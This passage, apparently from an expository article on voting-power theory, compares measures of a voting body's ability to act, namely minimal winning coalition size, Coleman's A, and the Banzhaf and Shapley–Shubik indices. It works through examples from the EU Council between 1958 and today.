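| Rule | L | B | A | Share of deadlocks | h(0.2) | h(0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [3; 1, 1, 1, 1, 1] | 3 | 3 | 1/2 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| [4; 3, 1, 1, 1, 1] | 2 | 2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| [5; 5, 1, 1, 1, 1] | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| [9; 3, 3, 3, 1, 1] | 3 | 1 | 1/8 | 3/4 | 0.01 | 0.51 |

The first is an ordinary committee of equals. In the second, the heavy member needs one partner, and the other four can win without the heavy member only if they all agree. The third is a dictatorship. L falls from three to one across these bodies, yet none of them can deadlock if everyone votes. The fourth has the same L as the committee of equals but gives three members a veto, and three quarters of its divisions are deadlocks. The size of L alone therefore doesn't determine whether a body can deadlock.

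A theorem by Axenovich and Roy helps to explain why L fails here. If a weighted body never deadlocks and all its minimal winning coalitions have the same size, it must be a simple majority vote among an odd number of members, with everyone else powerless. A dictatorship is the case of one member. In every other weighted body without deadlock, the minimal winning coalitions differ in size, and L reflects only the smallest size. For example, the rule [4; 3, 1, 1, 1, 1] has minimal winning coalitions of two members and of four.

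They also looked for another simple figure that would rank rules by A. They tried the number of members with a veto, the number with any power at all and the size of the smallest blocking coalition, but none of these worked. A body with three vetoes can be more able to act than a body of the same size with one. For example, the six-member body [3; 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0] has three members with a veto and eight winning coalitions, while [6; 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1] has one member with a veto and only six winning coalitions, because that member also needs at least four of the other five.

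Pacts between members can change A without changing L. Coleman observed that a coalition inside a body can raise or lower the body's power to act, depending on how restrictive the coalition's own rules are. Suppose Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg had agreed in 1958 to cast their five votes together. Two large states would then have needed the bloc's five votes to win. If the bloc had voted yes whenever at least two of its three members wanted to, A would have risen from 14/64 to 20/64. If it had voted yes only when all three agreed, A would have fallen to 11/64. In both cases the three large states could still have passed a proposal without the bloc, so L would have stayed at three.

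L does matter in two situations. One is when support is rare. The Council had L = 3 and A = 0.22, while a committee of six equals that decides by majority has L = 4 and A = 0.34. At most levels of support the committee is more likely to pass a proposal, but below p = 0.1 the Council is more likely to, because three supporters can be enough. This advantage is small in absolute terms, since at p = 0.1, where the two bodies have the same chance of passing a proposal, each passes only about one in 800. It would matter mainly to somebody who could bring many unpopular proposals and needed only one to succeed.

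The other situation is when every agreement requires time, money or concessions, as in Aziz's example of the outsider who has to pay bribes. But a proposer benefits from a small L only if they know which members to approach and can win them over. Such a proposer needed three states in the Council and four in the committee of equals. A proposer who approached states at random needed 4.55 on average in the Council, but still four in the committee.

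### Large bodies with a fixed quota share

With the quota fixed at 75%, A falls quickly as the number of members grows. Felsenthal and Machover illustrate this by treating equally weighted votes as coin tosses. Three or more heads in four tosses is fairly common, but 75 or more in a hundred practically never happens. The table adds L and the average of h to their example.

| Members | L | A | Average of h over all p |
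|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| 16 | 12 | 0.04 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 75 | 0.0000003 | 0.26 |

Kirsch proves the general result. If all n members have equal weight and the quota is a fixed share r of the total, with r above one half, then

A ≤ e^(−2(r − ½)²n),

so A shrinks at least exponentially as members join. The Shapley–Shubik version does not vanish. It tends to 1 − r, which is 0.25 here. With equal weights this is easy to check, because a random sign-up always takes exactly L members, so the average of h is 1 − L/(n + 1).

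Both results follow from the shape of the passage curve. In a large body the share of members who vote yes is almost certain to be close to p, so the proposal nearly always passes if p is above r and nearly always fails if p is below it. The curve therefore approaches a step at p = r. With a hundred members and a 75% quota, a proposal passes about 16% of the time when p is 0.7 and about 91% of the time when p is 0.8. A is the height of the curve at p = ½, which is to the left of the step, so A goes to zero. The average of h goes to the area under the step, which is 1 − r.

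An A close to zero in a large body therefore means that proposals with lukewarm support fail, though a proposal with enough support still passes. How often the body acts depends largely on whether its members' views move together. A large body with a high quota passes almost nothing if each member's opinion is an independent coin toss, but it does pass proposals that appeal to nearly everybody.

Kirsch extends the result to unequal weights, crediting it to Langner. A body behaves like a large one if the sum of the squared weight shares, Σwᵢ², is close to zero, so that no member holds much of the total. The bound on A in *Average Weights and Power in Weighted Voting Games* has the same form as Kirsch's, but replaces n with 1/Σwᵢ², a kind of effective number of members. Such bounds are of little use for small bodies. For the Council of six, the effective number was about 5.1, and the bound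 comes to 0.65, far above the actual 0.22.

The same paper has a more accurate formula for the average A of bodies whose weights are drawn at random, with every split of the total equally likely:

A ≈ 1 − Φ(√(2(n + 1)) × (r − ½)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal curve. With the Council's quota share of 12/17, it gives 0.22 for six members, so the Council of 1958 was about as able to act as a typical body of its size. It gives 0.15 for twelve members and 0.06 for 27. For 27 equal members with the same quota share, A is only 0.01. Unequal weights slow the decline because one heavy member's vote moves the total a long way, which makes very high totals more common. So above a quota of one half, concentrating the votes tends to raise A, while it lowers L or leaves it alone.

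### A few large members among many small ones

In a company, a few large shareholders may hold much of the stock while thousands of people hold the rest. The results for large bodies don't apply, because some members keep a substantial share however many small ones there are. Lindner proves that as the small members become more numerous and each one's weight becomes negligible, the share of their votes in favour settles at p. In the limit they add no uncertainty, so the outcome depends only on how the large members vote, with the quota reduced by p times the small members' total weight.

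Suppose three founders own 20%, 15% and 10% of a company, and 5,500 small shareholders own 0.01% each, or 55% in all. If everyone votes by coin toss, the small shareholders contribute about 27.5% in favour of any resolution, and the founders must supply the rest of the votes needed to pass it.

| Quota | Founders must supply | Founders needed | A | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 50% | 22.5% | Any two | 1/2 | 504 |
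| Two thirds | 39.2% | All three | 1/8 | 2,170 |
| 75% | 47.5% | Not enough in total | About 0 | 3,003 |

Under the first quota, the company is as free of deadlock as a committee of three, even though no coalition of fewer than 504 shareholders can pass anything. L is large because the founders' 45% falls just short of a majority and filling the gap takes hundreds of tiny holdings. When the small shareholders split about evenly, there are always enough votes to fill it. L is the minimum number of shareholders whose agreement a proposer must obtain, which matters if small shareholders usually stay away.

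Lindner shows that A approaches its limit quickly when the small holdings are of similar size. The exceptions are quotas almost equal to the total vote that some group of large members can expect on its side, because small fluctuations then decide the result. Felsenthal and Machover had claimed without proof that A tends to fall as a body grows if its quota stays at a fixed percentage above 50%. The theorem confirms this for bodies with no large members.

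A need not fall at every step, because votes come in whole numbers. In 1958 the Council's quota was 12 of 17 votes, just under 71%. A quota of exactly 71% would have required 13 votes and cut A to 10/64. Lindner also calculates that with a quota of exactly 71% throughout, A would have risen from 0.131 to 0.137 between 1973 and 1981, even though the Council gained a member.

### Raising the quota

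Leech and Machover studied the effect of the quota alone in a planned Council of 27 states. Raising the quota while keeping the weights fixed changes both the distribution of power among members and the body's ability to act. To separate the two effects, they recalculated the weights at every quota from 51% to 99% so that each state's normalised Banzhaf index stayed proportional to the square root of its population.

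| Quota | A |
|---|---|
| 51% | 0.466 |
| 55% | 0.335 |
| 60% | 0.197 |
| 65% | 0.101 |
| 70% | 0.046 |
| 75% | 0.019 |
| 78% to 99% | 0.015 |

Raising the threshold from 51% to 60% more than halves A, and at 70% A is less than a tenth of its value at 51%. A stops falling at 78%, but with the fixed weights of the Treaty of Nice it would have kept falling towards 2⁻²⁷, which is less than one in a hundred million.

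Where A levels off, Germany's weight starts to rise in a straight line towards 100% of the total, and the other weights shrink towards zero. Leech and Machover call the explanation an open problem, but their own figures suggest one. At these quotas Germany belongs to every winning coalition, so it has a veto. Suppose a proposal needs Germany and a share s of the other members' weight. One can write this rule with any higher quota q by giving Germany a weight of (q − s)/(1 − s), which rises linearly with q and reaches 1 when q does. The quotas of 78% and 99% therefore describe essentially the same rule, with the same winning coalitions and the same values of A and L.

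A low A has a benefit if some proposals are bad. Lindner studies how often a voting body reaches the right answer when its members are trying to find it. Suppose each member of the 1958 Council judges a proposal correctly with probability 0.7. With the actual quota of twelve votes, the Council passes 56% of good proposals and blocks 96% of bad ones. With a quota of nine, a bare majority of the votes, it passes 84% of good proposals and blocks 84% of bad ones. If half of all proposals are good, the lower quota gives the right result more often, 84% of the time compared with 76%. The higher quota is better only if bad proposals are much more common than good ones, or if passing a bad one does much more harm than blocking a good one.

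## What the Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik indices say about effectiveness

L and A describe a voting body as a whole. Most research on weighted voting instead measures each member's power, usually with the Banzhaf index or the Shapley–Shubik index. In the most commonly quoted forms of these indices, the members' figures add up to one. These figures measure how the members share power, but not how much the body can do. Five members with one vote each get 1/5 apiece under both indices, whether passing a proposal takes three of them or all five. But requiring all five instead of three raises L from 3 to 5 and lowers A from 1/2 to 1/32.

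However, both indices are computed from counts of decisive votes, and these counts are related exactly to A and the passage curve h(p), and more loosely to L.

### Two ways to count decisive votes

Lionel Penrose, a British geneticist and psychiatrist, published the first scientific measure of voting power in 1946. The United Nations was new, and he wanted to know how many votes each nation should have in a world assembly. According to Felsenthal and Machover's *Voting Power Measurement* (2004), he began with how often a member is on the winning side. If everyone votes by coin toss, even a member whose vote never matters is on the winning side half the time, so Penrose measured power by the excess over one half. In 1952 he doubled the figure, which made it equal to the probability that the member's vote decides the outcome. Few people noticed his work, and John Banzhaf, an American lawyer,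 reached the same idea independently in 1965. Banzhaf was criticising weighted voting as a way to meet the US Supreme Court's ruling that citizens' votes should count equally.

This probability, the absolute Banzhaf index, is the number of winning coalitions in which the member is critical, divided by 2ⁿ⁻¹, the number of ways the others can vote. A member is critical if the coalition would lose without them. *Voting Power* (Napel 2017) gives a shortcut for the count, which is to subtract the number of winning coalitions without the member from the number with the member. Every winning coalition without the member also wins when the member joins, so the subtraction removes exactly the coalitions in which the member is not critical.

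In the Council of 1958, France belonged to twelve of the fourteen winning coalitions and was absent from two, so it was critical in ten. Belgium belonged to ten and was absent from four, so it was critical in six. Luxembourg belonged to seven and was absent from seven, so it was critical in none. Dividing these counts by 32 gives 10/32, 6/32 and 0. The counts for all six states add up to 42, so the normalised indices are 10/42, 6/42 and 0.

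Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik published their index in 1954. In each ordering of the n members, the deciding member is the one who completes a winning coalition as members join in that order. A member's index is the share of the n! orderings in which that member decides. If a member turns a losing coalition of s others into a winning one, exactly those others come before the member in s!(n − s − 1)! orderings, so each such coalition adds s!(n − s − 1)!/n! to the member's index.

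With six states, this weight is 1/60 when two or three other states come first and 1/30 when four do. France could complete ten coalitions, of which one contained two other states, five contained three, and four contained four. Its index is therefore 1/60 + 5/60 + 8/60 = 14/60. Belgium could complete three coalitions of three other states and three of four, so its index is 3/60 + 6/60 = 9/60.

| State | Votes | Absolute Banzhaf | Normalised Banzhaf | Shapley–Shubik |
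|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, Germany, Italy (each) | 4 | 10/32 = 0.313 | 10/42 = 0.238 | 14/60 = 0.233 |
| Belgium, Netherlands (each) | 2 | 6/32 = 0.188 | 6/42 = 0.143 | 9/60 = 0.150 |
| Luxembourg | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 17 | 42/32 = 1.313 | 1 | 1 |

The last two columns are close here, and Napel notes that under a weighted rule the two indices never rank two members in opposite orders. But Dubey and Shapley's *Mathematical Properties of the Banzhaf Power Index* (1979) describes the indices as comparable but not equivalent, and finds striking differences when a body has many small voters.

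### Shares of power and amounts of power

Machover's *Notions of A Priori Voting Power* compares power with wealth. Two populations can have the same distribution of relative wealth even though one is much richer. In his example, each of seven equal members has a seventh of the power under any quota. Under simple majority, a member's vote decides the outcome in 20 of the 64 ways the others can vote, so the absolute Banzhaf index is 5/16. Under unanimity, it decides the outcome only when all six others vote yes, so the index is 1/64.

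Machover adds that some members may prefer unanimity. A government that expects to agree with the others about half the time is better off with majority voting, but one that expects to disagree with them, which he calls the "Thatcher-in-Europe syndrome", wants unanimity because the body can do least under that rule.

A member's share can even fall while its power rises. Felsenthal and Machover compare the rule [3; 1, 1, 1, 0] with [3; 1, 1, 1, 1], in which the fourth member gains a vote. The first member's share falls from 1/3 to 1/4, but its absolute index rises from 1/4 to 3/8 because it now needs any two of three partners instead of two particular ones. A rises from 1/8 to 5/16, while L stays at three. Felsenthal and Machover say that it was common to read a smaller normalised index as a loss of power, and that they had treated the index improperly themselves. They trace the normalised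 index to Banzhaf's followers but cannot say who used it first.

The absolute index does not determine A either. Suppose five equal members can decide either by unanimity or under a rule that lets any one of them act alone, as with a fire alarm. A member's vote matters under unanimity only if the other four all vote yes, and under the fire-alarm rule only if they all vote no. Each member's absolute index is therefore 1/16 under both rules, but A is 1/32 under unanimity and 31/32 under the fire-alarm rule.

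### Power to prevent and power to initiate

Coleman separated these two cases by giving each member two measures. Suppose there are ω winning coalitions, and member i is critical in cᵢ of them. Member i's power to prevent action is cᵢ/ω, the share of winning coalitions that i could defeat by leaving. Member i's power to initiate action is cᵢ/(2ⁿ − ω), the share of losing coalitions that i could turn into winning ones by joining. The numerators are the same because each winning coalition that i can defeat by leaving corresponds to a losing coalition, the same one without i, that i can make winning by joining.

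If βᵢ is the absolute Banzhaf index, then cᵢ = 2ⁿ⁻¹βᵢ, and ω = 2ⁿA. Substituting these gives

power to prevent = βᵢ / 2A, and power to initiate = βᵢ / 2(1 − A).

The reciprocals of the power to prevent action and the power to initiate it add up to 2A/βᵢ + 2(1 − A)/βᵢ = 2/βᵢ. The absolute Banzhaf index is therefore the harmonic mean of the two, as Leech shows. For France in 1958, the power to prevent was 10/14, or 0.71, and the power to initiate was 10/50, or 0.20. Their harmonic mean is 2/(1.4 + 5) = 0.3125, which is 10/32. Belgium's power to prevent was 0.43, and its power to initiate was 0.12.

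France was therefore much more able to stop a proposal that would otherwise pass than to save one that would otherwise fail. Penrose's starting point leads to the same conclusion. When everyone votes by coin toss, France is on the winning side in 42 of the 64 outcomes. It votes for a proposal that passes in 12 of them and against one that fails in the other 30.

The table applies all these measures to five equal members.

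| Votes needed | L | A | Share of power, either index | Absolute Banzhaf | Power to prevent | Power to initiate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 31/32 | 1/5 | 1/16 | 1/31 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 1/2 | 1/5 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| 4 | 4 | 3/16 | 1/5 | 1/4 | 2/3 | 2/13 |
| 5 | 5 | 1/32 | 1/5 | 1/16 | 1 | 1/31 |

Raising the requirement from three votes to five gives every member a veto but leaves each with almost no ability to get a proposal passed. Each member's absolute Banzhaf index falls, and Coleman's measures show that the loss is in the power to initiate action rather than the power to prevent it.

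Napel calls Coleman's measures inessential rescalings of the Banzhaf index, while Leech, and Felsenthal and Machover, reply that they contain information the index lacks. Napel is right about comparisons between members under a single rule, because each measure multiplies every member's index by the same factor. But that factor depends on A, which changes when the rule does. For any member with some power, A equals the power to initiate divided by the sum of the two measures. For France this is 0.20/(0.71 + 0.20) = 0.22. Normalising either measure so that the members' values add up to one cancels the factor and gives the normalised Banzhaf index again, which removes the information about effectiveness.

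### The indices and the passage curve

Let dᵢ(p) be the probability that member i's vote decides the outcome when each other member independently supports the proposal with probability p. The absolute Banzhaf index is dᵢ(½).

If i alone becomes slightly more likely to vote yes, by an amount δ, the proposal's chance of passing rises by δ × dᵢ(p), because i's vote matters only when it is decisive. If every member becomes more likely to vote yes by the same small δ, the chance rises by about δ times the sum of all the dᵢ(p). The slope of the passage curve is therefore

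h′(p) = Σ dᵢ(p),

and at p = ½ it equals the sum of the absolute Banzhaf indices. For the Council, h(p) = p³ + 3p⁴ − 3p⁵, so the slope is 3p² + 12p³ − 15p⁴. At p = ½ this is 42/32, the total in the table of indices. If support rises from 50% to 51%, the chance of passing rises from 21.9% to 23.2%.

The sum of the members' absolute Banzhaf indices measures how strongly a body responds to changes in their opinions, not how easily it can act. A dictatorship and a simple majority among five equal members both have A = ½ and never deadlock, but the sum is 1 for the dictatorship and 1.875 for the majority. The majority responds more strongly because a shift in general opinion can change the outcome through five votes instead of one.

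The Shapley–Shubik index of member i is the average of dᵢ(p) over all values of p. For France, dᵢ(p) = p² + 2p³ − 3p⁴, and the average is 1/3 + 1/2 − 3/5 = 14/60. The members' indices add up to the total rise of the passage curve between p = 0 and p = 1. The curve rises from 0 to 1 under every rule that rejects a proposal nobody supports and passes one that everybody supports. The quota affects where the curve rises but not the total, so the total carries no information about effectiveness.

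### The position of the deciding member

A random draw connects the orderings with the curve. If each member draws a random number between 0 and 1 and the members line up from lowest to highest, every ordering is equally likely. As p rises from 0 to 1, each member starts supporting the proposal when p reaches that member's number. At any given p, each member is therefore a supporter with probability p, independently of the others, which is the assumption behind h(p).

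If member i's number is p, each other member is ahead of i with probability p. Member i is then the deciding member with probability dᵢ(p), so averaging over p gives the Shapley–Shubik index.

The proposal starts to pass when p reaches the deciding member's number. So h(p) is the probability that this number is at most p, and the average of h is one minus the number's mean. The k-th lowest of n random numbers has a mean of k/(n + 1). Therefore

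average of h = 1 − (mean position of the deciding member)/(n + 1).

This identity underlies the earlier example of signing up members in random order, with its mean of 4.55 states for the Council and an average h of 0.35. Each ordering determines which member decides and that member's position in the order. The Shapley–Shubik index uses only who decides, while the effectiveness of the rule depends on the position. Among five members with equal votes, each decides in a fifth of the orderings under any quota, but the deciding member is always third under simple majority and fifth under unanimity.

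The deciding member's position lies between L and n − B + 1, the limits given earlier. The members up to and including the deciding one together win, so there are at least L of them. Those from the deciding member onwards can together block, so there are at least B of them, and the deciding member can come no later than position n − B + 1. For the Council the limits are three and five, and in most orderings the deciding member is fifth.

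| Position of the deciding state | Orderings (of 720) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 36 | 5% |
| 4 | 252 | 35% |
| 5 | 432 | 60% |

The deciding state stands at position L only if France, Germany and Italy come first, which happens in one out of twenty orderings. In most orderings, five of the six states have to join before the coalition wins. L describes the most favorable orderings, which can be rare in a body with unequal weights.

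The deciding member's mean position also shows whether a body can deadlock, which L does not. A result in *Power Measures Derived from the Sequential Query Process* implies that, if two opposing sides can never both win, the mean position is the middle of the line, (n + 1)/2, when deadlock is impossible and later when it is possible. The Council can deadlock, and its mean position is 4.55, later than the middle of 3.5. The five-member rule [4; 3, 1, 1, 1, 1] cannot deadlock, so its mean position is three, the same as in a committee of five equals, even though L is only two.

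The same paper compares A with the average of h for every possible rule with four members. It finds that the two measures never rank two of these rules in opposite orders, although some rules tie on A but differ in their average h. The rankings can conflict when the rules are for bodies of different sizes. For example, unanimity among four members has an A of 0.06 and an average h of 0.20, while requiring twelve votes out of sixteen gives a lower A, 0.04, but a higher average h, 0.29.

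### Dividing the power to act among the members

In the late 1980s, the economists Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell introduced the "potential", a different way to connect a body with its members. It assigns one number to each game so that a player's value is the amount by which this number falls when the player leaves. Laruelle and Valenciano (2005) connect this idea with Coleman's A in *Potential and 'Power of a Collectivity to Act'*.

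For the absolute Banzhaf index, the potential is 2A. Suppose France leaves the Council of 1958 and the other five states still need twelve votes. Only two of their 32 coalitions win (Germany, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands, with or without Luxembourg). A falls from 7/32 to 2/32, and twice the difference is 10/32, which is France's index. If Belgium leaves instead, four of the remaining 32 coalitions win, so A falls by 3/32 and Belgium's index is 6/32. A member who always votes no lowers A by as much as one who leaves, so any member's absolute Banzhaf index is twice that amount.

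*The Potential of the Holler-Packel Value and Index* (Haradau and Napel, 2007) explains another consequence of having a potential. Suppose somebody pays members to leave one at a time, giving each its index in the body that remains at that point. The total payment is the same in any order. If France leaves the Council first, it receives 10/32. Germany then receives 4/32, and the other four states receive nothing because they have only nine votes and need twelve. If Belgium leaves first, it receives 6/32 and France then receives 8/32, after which the rest cannot reach twelve votes. The total in both cases is 14/32, which is 2A.

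The Shapley–Shubik index always adds up to one, but it too has a potential, which varies with the rule. The potential is the sum of Wₖ / (k × C(n, k)) over all sizes k, where Wₖ is the number of winning coalitions with k members. It is 0.78 for simple majority among five equals, 0.20 for unanimity among five and 0.48 for the Council. *Potential, voting, and power* proposes that the members' power should add up to this number instead of one, which would at least distinguish majority from unanimity.

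The Coleman–Shapley index divides A itself among the members. A starts at zero, with nobody taking part. Members then enter in random order, and those who have entered vote by coin toss while the rest count as voting no. An entry never lowers A, and a member's index is the average amount by which its entry raises A. The order can be read as running from the members most interested in a proposal to those least interested. For the Council, the index is 0.054 for each large state, 0.028 each for Belgium and the Netherlands, and 0 for Luxembourg. The total is the Council's A, 14/64 or 0.219.

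All three indices come from the same curve, dᵢ(p). The absolute Banzhaf index is its height at p = ½, and the Shapley–Shubik index is the whole area under it. The Coleman–Shapley index is the area from p = 0 to p = ½, because when a share t of the other members has entered, each of them supports a proposal with probability t/2. The members' areas add up to the rise of the passage curve over that range, from 0 to h(½) = A.

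The three indices also share three mathematical properties. Members that the rule treats alike get equal figures, and a member whose vote never matters gets zero. The third property is a "transfer" condition: for any two rules, a member's power under the first plus its power under the second equals its power when a proposal must pass both plus its power when passing either is enough. Once an index has these properties, the total that its figures must reach determines the rest, so the choice between the indices is largely a choice about what the members are dividing. The total is one for the Shapley–Shubik index, A for the Coleman–Shapley index and Σcᵢ/2ⁿ⁻¹ for the absolute Banzhaf index.

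The Coleman–Shapley index also splits the effect of a member's absence in two. If France stays away, A falls by 0.156. France's own index accounts for 0.054 of this. The other 0.102, about two thirds, is the fall in its partners' indices and reflects what they can no longer achieve without France.

### Influence or a share of a prize

Coleman objected to the Shapley–Shubik index on two grounds. The first, described earlier, was that the winners of most votes have no fixed prize to share. The second was that counting orderings gives coalitions of different sizes different weights. In the Council, a coalition that France completes after four other states counts twice as much as one that it completes after three. Coleman saw no reason for this and counted each coalition once.

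Felsenthal and Machover turn the first objection into a distinction between "I-power", a member's influence over whether a proposal passes, and "P-power", the share of a fixed prize a member can expect. Penrose, Banzhaf and Coleman measured I-power, while Shapley and Shubik measured P-power. Shapley wrote that "the acquisition of power is the payoff". Felsenthal and Machover find this implausible for a body such as the UN Security Council, whose decisions also affect the losing side and countries that have no vote.

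The distinction matters for effectiveness because the total amount of influence depends on the voting rule, while the size of a prize is set outside it. As Machover points out, this means nobody can say whether seven members have more P-power in total under majority voting or under unanimity. Influence also makes sense when the ballot is secret, whereas the winners could not divide a prize without knowing who voted with them.

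Shapley and Shubik claimed that any other way of assigning power would lead to logical inconsistency. Felsenthal and Machover reject this because the proof behind it covers a much wider class of games and does not hold when restricted to voting rules. In *Voting power*, Laruelle and Valenciano go further and question treating a voting rule as a game. They call this a sleight of hand that produced "a game where there were no players". A rule specifies which coalitions win, but it does not include any players with preferences or anything to gain.

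Defenders of the index have two main replies. Napel argues that real proposals are often open to negotiation, whereas in the coin-toss model they are take-it-or-leave-it offers from outside. If the most enthusiastic members join first, the deciding member is the least enthusiastic one whose vote the proposal needs, and that member can demand changes in return. Suppose members must choose a budget by simple majority and each has a preferred figure. The weighted median member's figure is the only one that no other can defeat, because the members who want a smaller budget hold less than half the votes, and so do those who want a larger one. If all orderings of the members' preferences are equally likely, a member's Shapley–Shubik index is its chance of being the weighted median member and getting the budget it wants.

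This is a good reason to use the index for influence over the *content* of a decision, and it does not depend on a prize. But it assumes that the members reach a decision, and the index does not measure the chance that negotiations fail.

Early critics objected that Shapley and Shubik's random orderings have every member eventually voting yes. *The roll call interpretation of the Shapley value* (Kurz and Napel, 2018) shows that the index doesn't need this assumption. In its model, members vote yes or no in random order, and one member's vote always settles the outcome, either by completing a winning coalition or by making one impossible. The paper proves that each member's chance of casting that vote equals its Shapley–Shubik index, under every voting rule, if and only if the votes are "exchangeable", meaning that the probability of any particular set of yes votes depends only on its size.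 Independent votes with the same probability of yes satisfy this condition, as do many patterns in which members influence one another.

Felsenthal and Machover accepted that a model with a shared, unknown p makes the index a measure of influence, but objected that it treats the members as "identical clones" and so assumes something about their behaviour that the rule does not contain. Kurz and Napel's theorem weakens this objection, since exchangeable votes can also be independent coin tosses. The theorem also shows that the index leaves out effectiveness completely. In such a roll call, France settles the outcome 14 times in 60 whatever the common p, so its index is the same at p = 0.1, when the Council passes about one proposal in 800, as at p = 0.9, when it passes 93% of them.

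## Calculations on real and proposed rules: the EU Council, the IMF and others

In the late 1990s the Council of the European Union had fifteen members, and 2,549 of their 32,768 possible coalitions could pass a proposal from the Commission. Felsenthal and Machover (2001), in *The Treaty of Nice and Qualified Majority Voting*, express this as odds of just under 12 to 1 against a proposal. They did not expect the Council to reject twelve proposals out of thirteen, because governments do not vote at random and the Commission normally makes sure that a proposal will pass before tabling it. They compare the figure to the steepness of a slope that diplomacy has to climb.

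Calculations like this one can show who can pass or block a proposal under a voting rule, and whether one rule leaves more room for deadlock than another. How often governments actually fail to agree also depends on what they want and how they bargain, so it can only be measured from the voting record.

### The Council from 1958 to the present

The table covers decisions on proposals from the Commission. It omits two short-lived rules, one for part of 2004 and one for the sixteen months after Croatia joined in 2013. L and B come from applying the running totals described earlier to the published weights and populations.

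| From | Members | Needed to pass | L | B | A | Deadlocked divisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 6 | 12 of 17 votes | 3 | 2 | 21.9% | 56% |
| 1973 | 9 | 41 of 58 votes | 5 | 2 | 14.7% | 71% |
| 1981 | 10 | 45 of 63 votes | 5 | 2 | 13.7% | 73% |
| 1986 | 12 | 54 of 76 votes | 7 | 3 | 9.8% | 80% |
| 1995 | 15 | 62 of 87 votes | 8 | 3 | 7.8% | 84% |
| 2004 | 25 | 232 of 321 votes, 13 states, 62% of population | 13 | 3 | 3.6% | 93% |
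| 2007 | 27 | 255 of 345 votes, 14 states, 62% of population | 14 | 3 | 2.0% | 96% |
| 2014 | 28 | 16 states, 65% of population | 16 | 4 | 11.3% | 77% |
| 2020 | 27 | 15 states, 65% of population | 15 | 4 | 13.2% | 74% |

The values of A up to 1995 are from Baldwin and Widgren (2003), in *The Draft Constitutional Treaty's Voting Reform Dilemma*, who call A the "passage probability". Życzkowski and Słomczyński give the figure for 2004, and Felsenthal and Machover give the one for 2007. For the last two rows, *Dimension of the Lisbon voting rules in the EU Council* (2015) counts 30,340,718 winning coalitions among 28 members, and Petróczy and Csató (2026), in *Voting Power in the Council of the European Union*, report 13.2% for the present 27 members.

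L stayed between 50% and 58% of the membership throughout, while A fell to less than a tenth of its original value between 1958 and 2007. Both happened because, until 2004, the governments kept the quota near 71% of the votes and gave each newcomer a weight in line with those of existing members. The half of the members with the most votes therefore always held roughly enough to win, which kept L near half. But when the quota is a fixed share of the votes above one half, A falls as the body grows. Felsenthal and Machover think the governments held the percentage steady to keep things as they were, and made decisions harder unintentionally.

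B tracked the change no better than L did. When Spain and Portugal joined in 1986, B rose from two to three, which on its own suggests that proposals had become harder to stop, but A fell by more than a quarter.

Both L and A rose between the Nice rules and the present ones, although a higher L is supposed to mean harder decisions. With 27 members in both cases (Croatia has joined and the United Kingdom has left), L went up from fourteen to fifteen and A increased more than sixfold. L does limit how high A can be. Half of all coalitions of 27 members have fourteen or more, and 35.1% have fifteen or more, so the extra state lowered the highest possible A from 50% to 35.1%. The lower limit made no difference because A had been only 2.0% under the Nice rules, far below either limit. The requirement of 74% of the votes had kept it there, and the new rule abolished those votes.

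### Twenty-three coalitions under the Treaty of Nice

Felsenthal and Machover calculated how much each of the three Nice conditions contributed. With 27 members, 2,718,774 coalitions had the required 255 votes. Sixteen of these had only thirteen members and so failed the majority-of-states test. Another seven, including the coalition of every member except Germany, the United Kingdom and France, failed the population test. The two extra conditions therefore removed only 23 coalitions, lowering A by less than 0.001 per cent of its value.

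Those 23 coalitions determined both L and B. The condition that decided nearly all outcomes set neither value. The majority test raised L from thirteen to fourteen, and the population test lowered B from four to three, though both tests rarely changed an outcome.

The quota was uncertain at first, because one declaration attached to the Treaty set it at 258 votes and another implied 255. L is fourteen and B is three under either quota, but the lower one allows 22% more winning coalitions. Felsenthal and Machover considered both quotas much too high and warned of "immobilism".

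Baldwin and Widgren reached a similar conclusion by a different comparison. They calculated that A would be 2.1% under the Nice reform, which was meant to let a larger Union decide efficiently. Simply extending the fifteen-member rule to 27 members, with the newcomers' votes set in proportion and a quota of 71%, would have given 2.5%. They acknowledge that the exact figure is useless as a forecast, because the Commission does not make random proposals, and use it only to compare rules.

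### How the present double majority works

A proposal from the Commission now needs the support of at least 55% of the states, and those states must have at least 65% of the Union's population. Since 55% of 27 is 14.85, the first condition requires fifteen states. This condition determines L, because five states are enough to meet the second. Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Poland have 66% of the population on the 2022 figures that Petróczy and Csató use, but they still need the support of ten more states, of any size.

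The population test matters more for blocking. Opponents need more than 35% of the population, and Germany and France together have 33.75%. Adding Denmark, with 1.3%, would bring them above 35%. To prevent three states from blocking, the Treaty requires a blocking minority to have at least four members, "failing which the qualified majority shall be deemed attained" (quoted in *Brexit*, 2018). Any 24 states can therefore pass a proposal, whatever their population, and B is four instead of three.

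This rule is another condition that changes B but not A. According to Petróczy and Csató, only 21 groups of three states have more than 35% of the population, so the rule turns just 21 of the 134 million coalitions from losing to winning. They leave it out of their calculations, as most researchers do. The rule still matters a good deal for working out how many other governments France and Germany need to block a proposal.

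The 65% population test limits A more than the fifteen-state test does. A would be 35.1% if any fifteen states were enough, and roughly 18% under the population test alone. Applying both tests lowers A to 13.2%, because the population test rules out more than three fifths of the coalitions that have enough states.

Rounding also has some effect. With 28 members, 55% of the states was 15.4, so a proposal needed the support of sixteen, or 57%. When the United Kingdom left, the requirement fell to fifteen of 27, or 55.6%. Under the headcount rule alone, this raises the share of coalitions that pass from 28.6% to 35.1%, which helps explain why A is higher now than in 2014.

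### Moving the thresholds

Before the governments settled on the present rule, Baldwin and Widgren calculated A for a range of double majorities in a Union of 27. Five of their results appear here, along with L and B calculated from the populations of the time.

| Population needed | States needed | L | B | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% (14) | 14 | 4 | 35.8% |
| 60% | 50% (14) | 14 | 3 | 21.9% |
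| 70% | 50% (14) | 14 | 3 | 9.2% |
| 50% | 60% (17) | 17 | 4 | 11.1% |
| 60% | 60% (17) | 17 | 3 | 8.5% |

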